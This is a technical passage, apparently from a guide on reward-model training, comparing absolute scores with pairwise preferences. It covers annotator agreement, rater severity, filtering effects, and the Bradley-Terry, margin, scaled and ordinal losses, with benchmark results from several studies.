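Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation method favors the model trained on the same kind of data. Their evidence for this is stronger for comparisons than for scores. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the score-trained model's 0.7-point lead could easily be chance. Scoring also tends to produce more ties, and each tie counted as half a win, which pulls win rates towards 50% and shrinks the gaps between them.

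A team that trains on converted preferences and tests only on more of them could miss a weakness that direct comparisons would reveal. Some of the test data should be direct comparisons, whichever kind of label the team trains on.

### The same annotators in one sitting

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, unlike the Mechanical Turk study, had the same annotators give the scores and the preference within one task. They could call one response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or declare neither valid, but they couldn't call two valid responses equal. The vendor sent each task to three to five annotators.

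The difference between the two helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. The published shares also allow a rough version of the earlier table. About 27% of tasks had tied helpfulness scores, and in 45.5% of those, or 12% of all tasks, the combined preference still favored one response. Another 7.4% of all tasks had different scores but no combined preference. The two labels can therefore match in at most about 80% of tasks. Given the correlation of 0.90, few of the tasks in that 80% can have had opposite winners.

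This probably overstates how well scores would predict an independent comparison, because the scores can influence the comparison. Someone who has just given two responses a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the 2 a minute later. The Mechanical Turk study has a different problem, which is that it adds disagreement between people to the effect of the method.

The 45.5% figure is the paper's main evidence that comparisons can separate responses that scores can't, but guessing alone could produce a figure in that region because of how the researchers combined the answers. They coded preferences from −3 to 3 with no zero, kept the three most similar answers for each pair, averaged them and rounded. If annotators see no difference between two responses and choose "slightly better" for one at random, three annotators will all choose the same side 25% of the time, and the pair then shows a preference.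 With four annotators, at least three agree 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three always agree, so a preference always appears.

Rounding may also contribute. If the helpfulness scores went through the same steps, responses averaging 2.67 and 3.33 would both round to 3, even though the annotators had recorded a difference. Converting each annotator's scores into preferences before combining them, as the voting method does, would preserve that difference.

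### How filtering raised agreement to 0.878

The paper reports agreement on preferences at three stages, using quadratic-weighted kappa:

| Stage | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All annotations | 0.489 |
| Three most similar answers per task, without the 10% of tasks where these spanned more than two points | 0.843 |
| Also without the 22% of tasks whose average rounded to 0 | 0.878 |

For example, answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 fail the second stage, because even the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. Answers of −1, −1 and 1 pass it but fail the last stage, because their average rounds to 0. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

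As with the HelpSteer2 scores, some of this rise is automatic. If three people answered each task at random, the same filter would discard nearly three quarters of the tasks, and the rest would have a kappa of about 0.8. A task with five valid answers can't fail the spread test, because at least three of the five people must have preferred the same response, and those three answers can differ by at most two points.

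Dropping uncertain pairs may still help training. But 0.878 measures agreement only on the pairs the researchers selected, and 0.489 better indicates how well two annotators agree on a new pair. The higher figure isn't evidence that comparisons are more reliable than scores unless the scores go through an equivalent filter.

### The same experts under both methods

The painting specialists from earlier provide a fairer test of reliability. Two days after the scoring, Zhao and colleagues had each specialist start comparing 612 pairs of the same 50 paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. They turned each specialist's comparisons into a ranking and measured agreement between specialists with Kendall's W, which was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. Agreement was higher for the comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

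Part of this advantage comes from having more data. For each quality, each specialist compared a painting with others about 24 times but scored it only once, so a mistake in one comparison affected the ranking less than a mistake in a score.

Converting the scores into preferences on the same 612 pairs narrows the gap between scoring and direct comparison. Agreement among five specialists, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.373 for direct preferences and 0.306 for converted ones. All five gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs when comparing directly and on 28.7% after conversion. Direct comparison still produced higher agreement, but the difference was smaller than one might expect, and the specialists often disagreed even with both paintings in front of them.

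Task order may explain some of the remaining difference. The specialists always scored the paintings first, so they knew them better by the time they compared them, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation. These figures also measure how well specialists agree with one another under each method, not whether one specialist's scores predict that specialist's own comparisons.

### Order from comparisons, level from scores

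Zhao and colleagues then combined the two kinds of data, using comparisons to order the paintings and a few trusted scores to fix the scale:

1. For each genre and quality, they chose three to six anchor paintings. These had average scores near 2, 3 or 4 and the least disagreement among the specialists.
2. They estimated every painting's latent quality q from the comparisons with Elo, a rating system from chess.
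3. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved the anchors 15% of the way back towards the values that their scores implied.
4. They converted the results to the 1-to-5 scale with a sigmoid whose constants a and b they fitted to the anchors.

An Elo update depends on how surprising the result is:

new q = old q + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The researchers used K = 32 for most pairs, so beating an equally rated painting, where the expected result is 0.5, added 16 points. The final conversion is:

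score = 1 + 4 × sigmoid(a × q + b)

Repeating the work with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives ties their own probability changed the scores by 0.16 points on average, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.995. Without the anchors, the average difference rose to 0.28. This shows that the choice of ranking formula hardly matters once the anchors are in place. Both versions used the same comparisons and anchors, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

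A reward model team would have to adapt the method. Any two of the 50 paintings in a genre could be compared, but responses are normally compared only with other responses to the same prompt. Each prompt would therefore need its own anchors, such as one good and one bad response whose scores the raters agreed on. The adapted method could be useful for a case like prompt C in the running example, where C1 and C2 both average 4. A direct comparison might settle which is better, while the scores would still show that neither is good.

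### Randomly assigned workers

*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used random assignment to compare the methods. Crowd workers judged how well replies to people's worries about vaccines built on an opinion the reader already held. Some workers scored single replies from 1 to 5, and others chose between two replies or called them equal.

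| | Scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers on the preference | 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Ties | 19.5% | 8.5% |

Fewer ties also make chance agreement more likely. If the winners split evenly between the two replies, workers would agree by chance about 36% of the time with scores and 43% with comparisons. Correcting for this gives kappas of roughly 0.13 and 0.26, so workers still agree more when comparing, but agreement is low with both methods.

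The scale may have put scoring at a disadvantage. It ran from "very poorly tailored" to "very well tailored", and in their own trials the researchers couldn't easily tell "well" from "very well".

Choosing better workers seems to have mattered at least as much as the method. For the next round, Stureborg and colleagues invited back only the top 8% of workers, paid them more and gave them regular feedback. Agreement on direct comparisons rose from 57.3% to 73.2%. The replies in that round also came from stronger models, so the workers don't account for all of the rise.

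Stureborg and colleagues also trained automatic evaluators on either scores or preferences, then tested how often the evaluators picked the reply that people had preferred in direct comparisons. BERT, a small language model, was right 80.8% of the time when trained on scores and 77.0% when trained on preferences. A version of Llama 2 did better with preferences (73.9%) than with scores (68.7%). The researchers suggest that scores can help because they record how much better one reply is. However, most of the training scores were averages of 100 ratings by GPT-4-Turbo, which are much finer-grained than one person's whole-number rating from 1 to 5.

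### When a direct comparison is worth paying for

Comparisons should help most when a rater would give two responses the same score. In both human studies that allowed and measured ties, people produced fewer ties when comparing responses than when scoring them. But close pairs are hard to order with any method. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), two language models scored records from 1 to 7. Their scores put 68% to 76% of all pairs in the same order as human ratings, but only 61% to 66% of pairs that people had rated one point apart. When each model compared the records directly instead, agreement rose by 0 to 4.2 percentage points overall and by about as much on the close pairs.

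Converted preferences can appear to agree perfectly with direct comparisons when the rating gaps are large. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people chose which of two captions fitted its image better, and their majority choice matched the order of existing ratings in every pair. However, according to the paper, many of the pairs had very different ratings. A match rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the rating gaps.

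The time needed for comparisons depends on both the number of judgments and how long each one takes. The painting specialists spent about 7 hours on scores and 108 on comparisons. Their individual median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per score and from 21 to 28 seconds per comparison, so the difference came mainly from the number of pairs. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), five people took 10.7 seconds per comparison and 27.3 seconds per score. At those speeds, comparing every pair of responses takes less time than scoring each response when there are six or fewer.

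Neither result transfers directly to text. People can take in two paintings at a glance, but they have to read two long answers in full before comparing them, and reading may take up most of the time. If a prompt has only two responses and the team needs only pairs, one direct comparison is still the better choice, since it requires the same reading as two scores.

With four or more responses per prompt, combining scores with direct comparisons makes more sense. The team can score every response, convert clear score gaps into preferences, and collect direct comparisons only for the ties. In the 12-rater plan, comparing every pair once would take 3,600 comparisons for 600 prompts. If a quarter of the pairs tie, comparing only those would take 900, and the team would also have a score for every response.

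### A check that any project can run

How well conversion works depends on the raters, the scale and the responses, so published match rates are a poor substitute for a project's own. A check needs about 400 pairs:

1. Pick 100 pairs at each score gap of 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more points, using one rater's own scores for both responses in a pair.
2. At least a week later, show that rater the two responses side by side, in random order, and ask which is better. Allow "equal" as an answer.
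3. Ask a rater who has never seen the prompt to make the same comparison.
4. For each gap, count how often the converted preference matches the new rater's choice, how often it names the opposite winner, and how often the new rater sees a tie.

This takes 800 comparisons, or about 67 for each of 12 raters. The table shows what to expect if response quality and the noise in each score both have a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the previous section. It leaves out ties in the direct comparisons.

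| Score gap | Match if a comparison is as noisy as the difference between two scores | Match if comparisons had no noise | Margin of error with 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 61% | 69% | 9 to 10 points |
| 2 points | 72% | 84% | 7 to 9 points |
| 3 points | 81% | 93% | 5 to 8 points |

Noise alone would produce a 61% match rate at a gap of one point, so that rate doesn't prove that scoring and comparing measure different things. If the rate is still near 61% at a gap of three points, something other than noise is causing mismatches. The team should then read the mismatched pairs and look for a pattern, such as long responses that get higher scores but lose direct comparisons.

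To test whether the method itself makes a difference, the team can measure how often the original rater's direct choices agree with the new rater's, and how often the original rater's converted preferences do. Since both rates involve the same two people, a higher rate for the direct choices is good evidence that comparing responses directly is more reliable than converting scores. Ties should count as half a match in both rates.

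This comparison has to pool all the pairs and weight them by how common each gap is in the project, because the sample contains more large gaps than the real data and would otherwise make conversion look better than it is. For example, if 40% of a project's pairs have a gap of one point, 20% a gap of two and 10% a gap of three, the 61%, 72% and 81% in the table average 67% with weighting and 71% without it.

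If the two raters' direct choices agree clearly more often than chance on pairs with a score gap of zero, the scores are missing real differences and direct comparisons of these pairs are worth buying. If the choices agree no more often than chance, the team can leave these pairs out of the training data and save the cost of comparing them.

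## Training the reward model on scores, pairs or both

A team with scores, pairs or both must choose a loss, the number that training minimizes. After each batch of examples, training adjusts the model to lower the loss, by an amount that depends on the gradient. The loss determines how much calibration matters and what the trained model's rewards mean.

### Squared error on scores

The most direct way to use absolute scores is regression, in which the reward model predicts the score itself:

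squared error = (r − score)²

With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so a prediction 2 points off gets twice the correction of one that is 1 point off. If several raters scored the same response, the prediction settles at their mean, which is 5.33 for A1 in the running example (scores of 7, 4 and 5). The rewards stay in the units of the scale, so a team can set a cut-off for acceptable responses. But squared error treats all steps on the scale as equal, and the steps between ordinal scores may not be.

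### Losses for pairs

For a pair, let d be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other one. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice:

Bradley-Terry loss = −log(sigmoid(d))

The gradient pushes d, the preferred response's reward minus the other's, upwards with a strength of 1 − sigmoid(d), the probability the model gives to the wrong response. This strength is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and 0.02 when the preferred response leads by 4, so training concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

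This loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. Two variants add the preference strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better" in HelpSteer2's preference labels. Meta introduced the first in 2023 for its Llama 2 models, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the second:

margin loss = −log(sigmoid(d − m))

scaled loss = −m × log(sigmoid(d))

Suppose a rater called one response much better (m = 3) and the model scores it only 1 higher than the other. The table gives the three losses for this pair and how strongly each loss pushes the model to widen the gap. The last two columns give the push if the model had scored the preferred response 3 higher or 3 lower.

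| Loss | Loss at d = 1 | Push at d = 1 | Push at d = 3 | Push at d = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Margin | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 2.86 |

When the reward model scores the right response 1 point above the other, the ordinary loss gives that response a 73% chance of winning, so the gradient is small. The scaled loss triples the gradient, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. The margin loss treats the lead of 1 as a deficit of 2, and its gradient is still large at a lead of 3.

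The paper that introduced the scaled loss argues that such a high loss on a correct prediction could lead the model away from it. But the push for this pair is still toward the correct order. A more likely problem is that training spends effort widening gaps between responses the model already orders correctly. The two variants also differ on serious mistakes. At d = −3, the margin adds almost nothing to the ordinary push, while scaling triples it.

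Scaling the loss also changes the probabilities the model predicts. If one rater strongly prefers A and three slightly prefer B, a model trained with the ordinary loss predicts a 25% chance that a rater prefers A, which matches the votes. With the scaled loss, the strong vote weighs as much as the three slight ones combined, so the model predicts 50%.

In Meta's own test, the margin helped slightly. Accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons rose from 62.5% without a margin to 62.9% with margins of up to 3, and to 63.0% with margins a third of that size. The larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on the closest pairs. They also pushed the rewards into a high clump and a low clump, which worried Meta because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

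Soft labels need another version of the loss. If p is the soft label for A, and d is now A's reward minus B's:

soft-label loss = −p × log(sigmoid(d)) − (1 − p) × log(sigmoid(−d))

This loss is smallest when sigmoid(d) equals p. A label of 0.67 therefore moves the gap towards about 0.7, and the 0.5 label for C1 against C2 moves their rewards towards being equal. With a single hard label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no finite gap at which it is smallest.

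### What uncorrected severity does to training

Severity does the most harm in regression, because the model is trained on one response at a time and severity doesn't cancel out. In the running example, the estimated variance was 2.98 for severity and 0.52 for the remaining noise. If every score came from a different, randomly assigned rater, severity would raise the noise variance from 0.52 to 3.50, and a team would need nearly seven times as many scores to reach the same precision.

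When raters aren't assigned to prompts at random, more data won't remove the bias caused by differences in their strictness. If the strictest raters score all the medical prompts, the regression model learns to score medical answers too low.

A Bradley-Terry model avoids both problems if one rater scored both responses in each pair, because the rater's severity cancels. When the two scores come from different raters, differences in severity can make the label wrong. For a true gap of 2 points, the error rates calculated earlier (7.9% with one rater and 15.9% with two uncalibrated ones) would produce learned reward gaps of about 2.5 and 1.7. If the team assigned raters at random, the model still ranks the responses correctly, but it gives the better one a lower probability of being preferred.

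The margin and scaled losses are vulnerable to differences in how much of the scale raters use. In the running example, if m is each rater's raw score gap, Rater 2 supplies 7 of the 12 points of weight under the scaled loss, or 58%. Under the ordinary loss, Rater 2 supplies three of the eight votes, or 38%. Converting the scores to z-scores first lowers Rater 2's share of the weight under the scaled loss to 48%.

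### Scores and pairs for the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared regression and pairwise training on the same prompts and responses. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on either the annotators' absolute scores or their direct preferences. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher reward. The overall score averages accuracy over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

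Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, and regression on all five of the dataset's attributes scored 92.4. The pairwise results depended on the loss and on the starting point:

| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Scaled, with extrapolation | – | 94.1 |

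Extrapolation multiplies the change in weights from the regression model to the scaled model by 1.52.

The researchers conclude that neither format has a clear advantage as long as the loss uses preference strength, and that scores and preferences complement each other. The order of training also mattered. Regression that started from a pairwise model reached only 92.2, probably because pairwise rewards can run from about −35 to 5 while helpfulness scores run from 0 to 4.

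These differences are small. A score near 93% on 2,985 tasks has a margin of error of at least 0.9 points, although testing every model on the same tasks makes the comparisons somewhat more precise. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, which inflates all the results. When they removed 42 training prompts that shared some wording with the benchmark's, the 93.7% score fell to 93.3%, only 0.3 points above regression alone. Cleaning the data made a larger difference. Without the disagreement filters described in the previous section, and with all annotations instead of the three most similar, the score fell from 93.7% to 92.3%.

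When a reward model is used to train a language model, the choice of reinforcement learning method can matter more than whether the reward model was trained on scores, pairs or both. The researchers used the reward model that scored 94.1 to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two methods, PPO and REINFORCE. They tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, with a GPT-4 model judging the responses. The language model scored 55.7 before this training, 58.6 after PPO and 85.0 after REINFORCE.

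### Training on converted pairs

Based on early experiments, the same researchers call pairs converted from scores "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry models in their introduction. In their appendices, the regression model scored 93.0. Scaled training starting from that model scored 92.9 with converted pairs and 93.7 with direct preferences.

That test puts conversion at a disadvantage. The regression model had already learned from the scores that the researchers converted, so the converted pairs could add little new information. The result shows that direct preferences add information to scores, but not how a model trained only on converted pairs would compare with one trained only on direct preferences.

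A second experiment comes closer to that. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of pair using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. They used GPT-4 models to judge the results on three benchmarks.

| | MT Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Converted pairs | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
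| Direct preferences | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |

Direct preferences did better on all three. The difference on AlpacaEval 2 is too large to be explained by chance, but the difference on Arena Hard is less certain. Converted pairs made the language model worse on both benchmarks.

This is the best evidence here against relying on conversion alone, but it covers only one dataset and one conversion method. The researchers made pairs from differences in helpfulness, apparently using the dataset's combined scores. The voting method described earlier, or a scale that produces fewer ties, might work better.

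### Newer benchmarks and data

RewardBench was already becoming a less useful guide when these results came out. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) replaces most of the reused test material with new prompts from people, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The paper reports that scores on the new benchmark correlate highly with language model performance after training. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the task as picking the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

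The training data also have a successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers a wider range of tasks and languages. The matched comparison above used neither the new data nor the new benchmark, so its differences of a point or less may not hold with either.

### Learning the size of a preference

With the margin loss, someone has to decide that "much better" means a reward gap of 3 and not 2 or 5. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let training find these values. They use ordinal regression, the same idea as the threshold models for raters described earlier, except that the thresholds now divide the reward gap between two responses. For preference labels from −3 to 3:

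P(label is k or lower) = sigmoid(threshold above k − d)

Here d is A's reward minus B's, and positive labels favor A. Subtracting the probabilities for neighboring labels gives the probability of each label, and the loss is the negative log probability of the label the annotator chose.

Suppose the learned thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on A's side and -0.5, -1.5 and -3 on B's. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the probabilities are 12% for "A much better", 26% for "A better", 24% for "A slightly better", 20% for a tie, and 18% for the three labels in favor of B combined.

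If the annotator chose "much better", the ordinal loss is 2.13, the same as the margin loss in the earlier table. The two formulas are identical for the strongest label, except that the top threshold replaces the margin. They differ for weaker labels because the ordinal loss also penalizes a gap that is too wide. For "slightly better", the ordinal loss is 1.41 at a gap of 1 and 4.00 at a gap of 5, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss at a gap of 5 would be almost zero.

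Once a model puts every reward gap between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss, so they can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large thresholds.

They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, for a total of 12 settings. RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect small differences in content and resist differences in style. The symmetric version uses the same thresholds for both responses, and the asymmetric version learns them separately. The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for each threshold where the gap falls on the wrong side.

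| Loss | Average accuracy over 12 settings | Settings in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric version has the best average, but learned thresholds can't fully explain this, since the other two losses with learned thresholds did worse than the scaled and margin losses. The asymmetric version has only three more thresholds than the symmetric one, in a model with billions of parameters, yet it averages 3.5 points less. Either those thresholds matter a great deal or results vary widely between repeated runs, and the tables don't show how much they vary. All the models trained for eight passes through the data. HelpSteer2-Preference found that Bradley-Terry models overfit after one pass, so the older losses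 may have been at a disadvantage.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the symmetric model could predict preference strength. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Judging by the label shares in HelpSteer2-Preference, always guessing a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. So the model has learned something about strength, but the 72.5% figure overstates how much. The researchers also compared it with older models, fitting thresholds to those models after training. The older models came within one level only 37% to 49% of the time, which is worse than always guessing a tie, so they are a weak baseline.

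In one experiment, they moved preference labels by one level, for instance from "slightly better" to "better". Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they changed every label, compared with 84.3% for the model trained on clean labels. They attribute this to the thresholds, which can adjust to a consistent shift. The result suggests that the method tolerates annotators who overstate their preferences as a group. It is weaker evidence that the method tolerates annotators who each overstate or understate by a different amount, because the model learns only one set of thresholds for everyone.

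### Predicting a distribution over scores

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, train a reward model that spreads its judgment over the ratings 1 to 9 instead of giving a single number. They prompt a language model to rate a response, take the probabilities it gives to the nine digits, and rescale them to add up to 1. The chance that the chosen response beats the rejected one follows from the two distributions:

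P(chosen wins) = sum over ratings s of P(chosen gets s) × P(rejected gets less than s)

For example, suppose the chosen response is equally likely to get a 6 or a 7, and the rejected one a 5 or a 6. The chosen response has a 75% chance of winning, since it wins if it gets a 7, or if it gets a 6 and the other gets a 5. The remaining 25% is a tie at 6, which the formula counts as a failure. Training raises the probability of a win, and the final reward is the average rating, which is 6.5 for the chosen response and 5.5 for the rejected one.

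The method learns from ordinary preference pairs, so human raters never have to use the 9-point scale. Training moves the ratings of chosen responses towards 9 and those of rejected responses towards 1. The ratings therefore look absolute, although they aren't based on any human scores.

Chen and colleagues tie ratings to quality by labeling responses as good (rated 7 to 9), normal (4 to 6) or bad (1 to 3). If training only kept each response within its label's range, it would not favor a 9 over a 7 for a good response paired with a bad one. They therefore extend the rewarded combinations of ratings into a triangle, so that training also favors raising the chosen response's rating or lowering the rejected one's. Removing this extension lowered scores by 1.0 to 2.9 points on a benchmark of questions with checkable answers.

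Chen and colleagues claim gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but many of those use different base models and training data. In a fairer test, they trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and it scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower on the four benchmarks.

The quality labels had mixed effects. They improved results on checkable answers for all four model sizes, by 1.1 to 2.1 points, but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. Chen and colleagues suspect noise in the labels, which came from an AI model with simple manual correction. Their results on role-play conversations, with more careful human labels, support that explanation:

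| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Distribution over ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Distribution with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Here the distribution alone was barely better than the margin loss, and most of the further gain came from the labels. That is encouraging for teams that collect absolute scores, because those scores can supply such labels at no extra cost.

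It is less clear that the ratings measure absolute quality across the whole range. With the quality labels, the model rated most of the 100 good responses from 7 to 9 and most of the 100 poor ones from 1 to 3, but experts had picked those responses because they were clearly good or poor, and middling ones are harder to sort. Making the labels from raw scores would also bring differences in rater severity back into training. With the same three bands, C1 in the running example would be "normal" based on the 6 and 4 from Raters 1 and 3, but "bad" based on the 2 from Rater 2.

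### Pairwise rewards against human scores

Results from Llama 2 suggest that a reward model trained only on pairs can track absolute quality. The training data included more than a million comparisons that Meta collected itself. Annotators then scored responses on a 7-point scale, with three reviews per response. Average rewards rose with the human scores for both helpfulness and safety, and Meta concluded that it could use the rewards to judge single responses.

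A pairwise model's rewards can track absolute quality even though, as the first section showed, adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes no prediction. The model doesn't store a separate constant for each prompt. It computes every reward from the text, so if correct and complete answers win their comparisons on thousands of prompts, they will tend to get high rewards on new prompts too. Nothing in the loss guarantees this, and the average reward can rise steadily with raters' scores while many individual rewards are far off. A team that wants to use a pairwise model to measure absolute quality should calibrate its own raters' scores and then repeat Meta's check with them.

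### Contested pairs

A reward model can predict the majority's choice well without indicating how many people disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this using the individual judgments behind two datasets. For HelpSteer2, the paper converted each annotator's scores into a preference, counting a gap of 1 as slight and a larger gap as significant. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair directly. The paper called a pair contested if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs were contested.

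Most of these disagreements didn't look like mistakes. In samples the researchers read by hand, length differences contributed to the disagreement in 44% of the contested HelpSteer2 pairs and 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or minded less, contributed in 24% and 14%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and checked whether small reward gaps identified contested pairs. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

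| Reward model | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.482 | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 0.489 | 0.438 |
| Regression, combined scores | 0.488 | – |
| Regression, every annotator's score | 0.481 | – |
| Mean and variance for each response | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| Distribution over the five scores | 0.648 | – |

The first four models did slightly worse than chance, so they separated the two responses about as strongly in contested pairs as in the others. The reward model released with HelpSteer2-Preference, which combines regression and pairwise training, scored only 0.400 on MultiPref. Language models trained on such rewards learn to satisfy one side of a disagreement as strongly as they learn to avoid a clear error.

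Training on every annotator's label surprisingly didn't help, even though the Bradley-Terry loss can represent a split vote. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's reward is only about 0.4 higher than B's. But a reward model has to predict the split for responses it has never seen, and 10,000 or so pairs may be too few to learn which differences between responses annotators disagree about.

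The last two models in the table predict a spread as well as a level. The first gives each response a mean and a variance and matches the Bradley-Terry models at picking the preferred response. The second predicts how often annotators give each of the five scores. It is the best at finding contested pairs, although its result of 0.648 is still modest, and it picks the preferred response slightly less often than the Bradley-Terry model on majority labels (65.9% against 68.3%).

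Zhang and colleagues could train the second model only because they had each annotator's scores, which is another reason to keep them. But a model that learns from the spread of raw scores can treat differences in rater severity as disagreement. In the running example, A2 received a 6, a 1 and a 4, which looks like strong disagreement, although all three raters ranked it below A1. Centring changes the scores to −0.67, −2.17 and −0.83 and reduces the spread from 5 points to 1.5.
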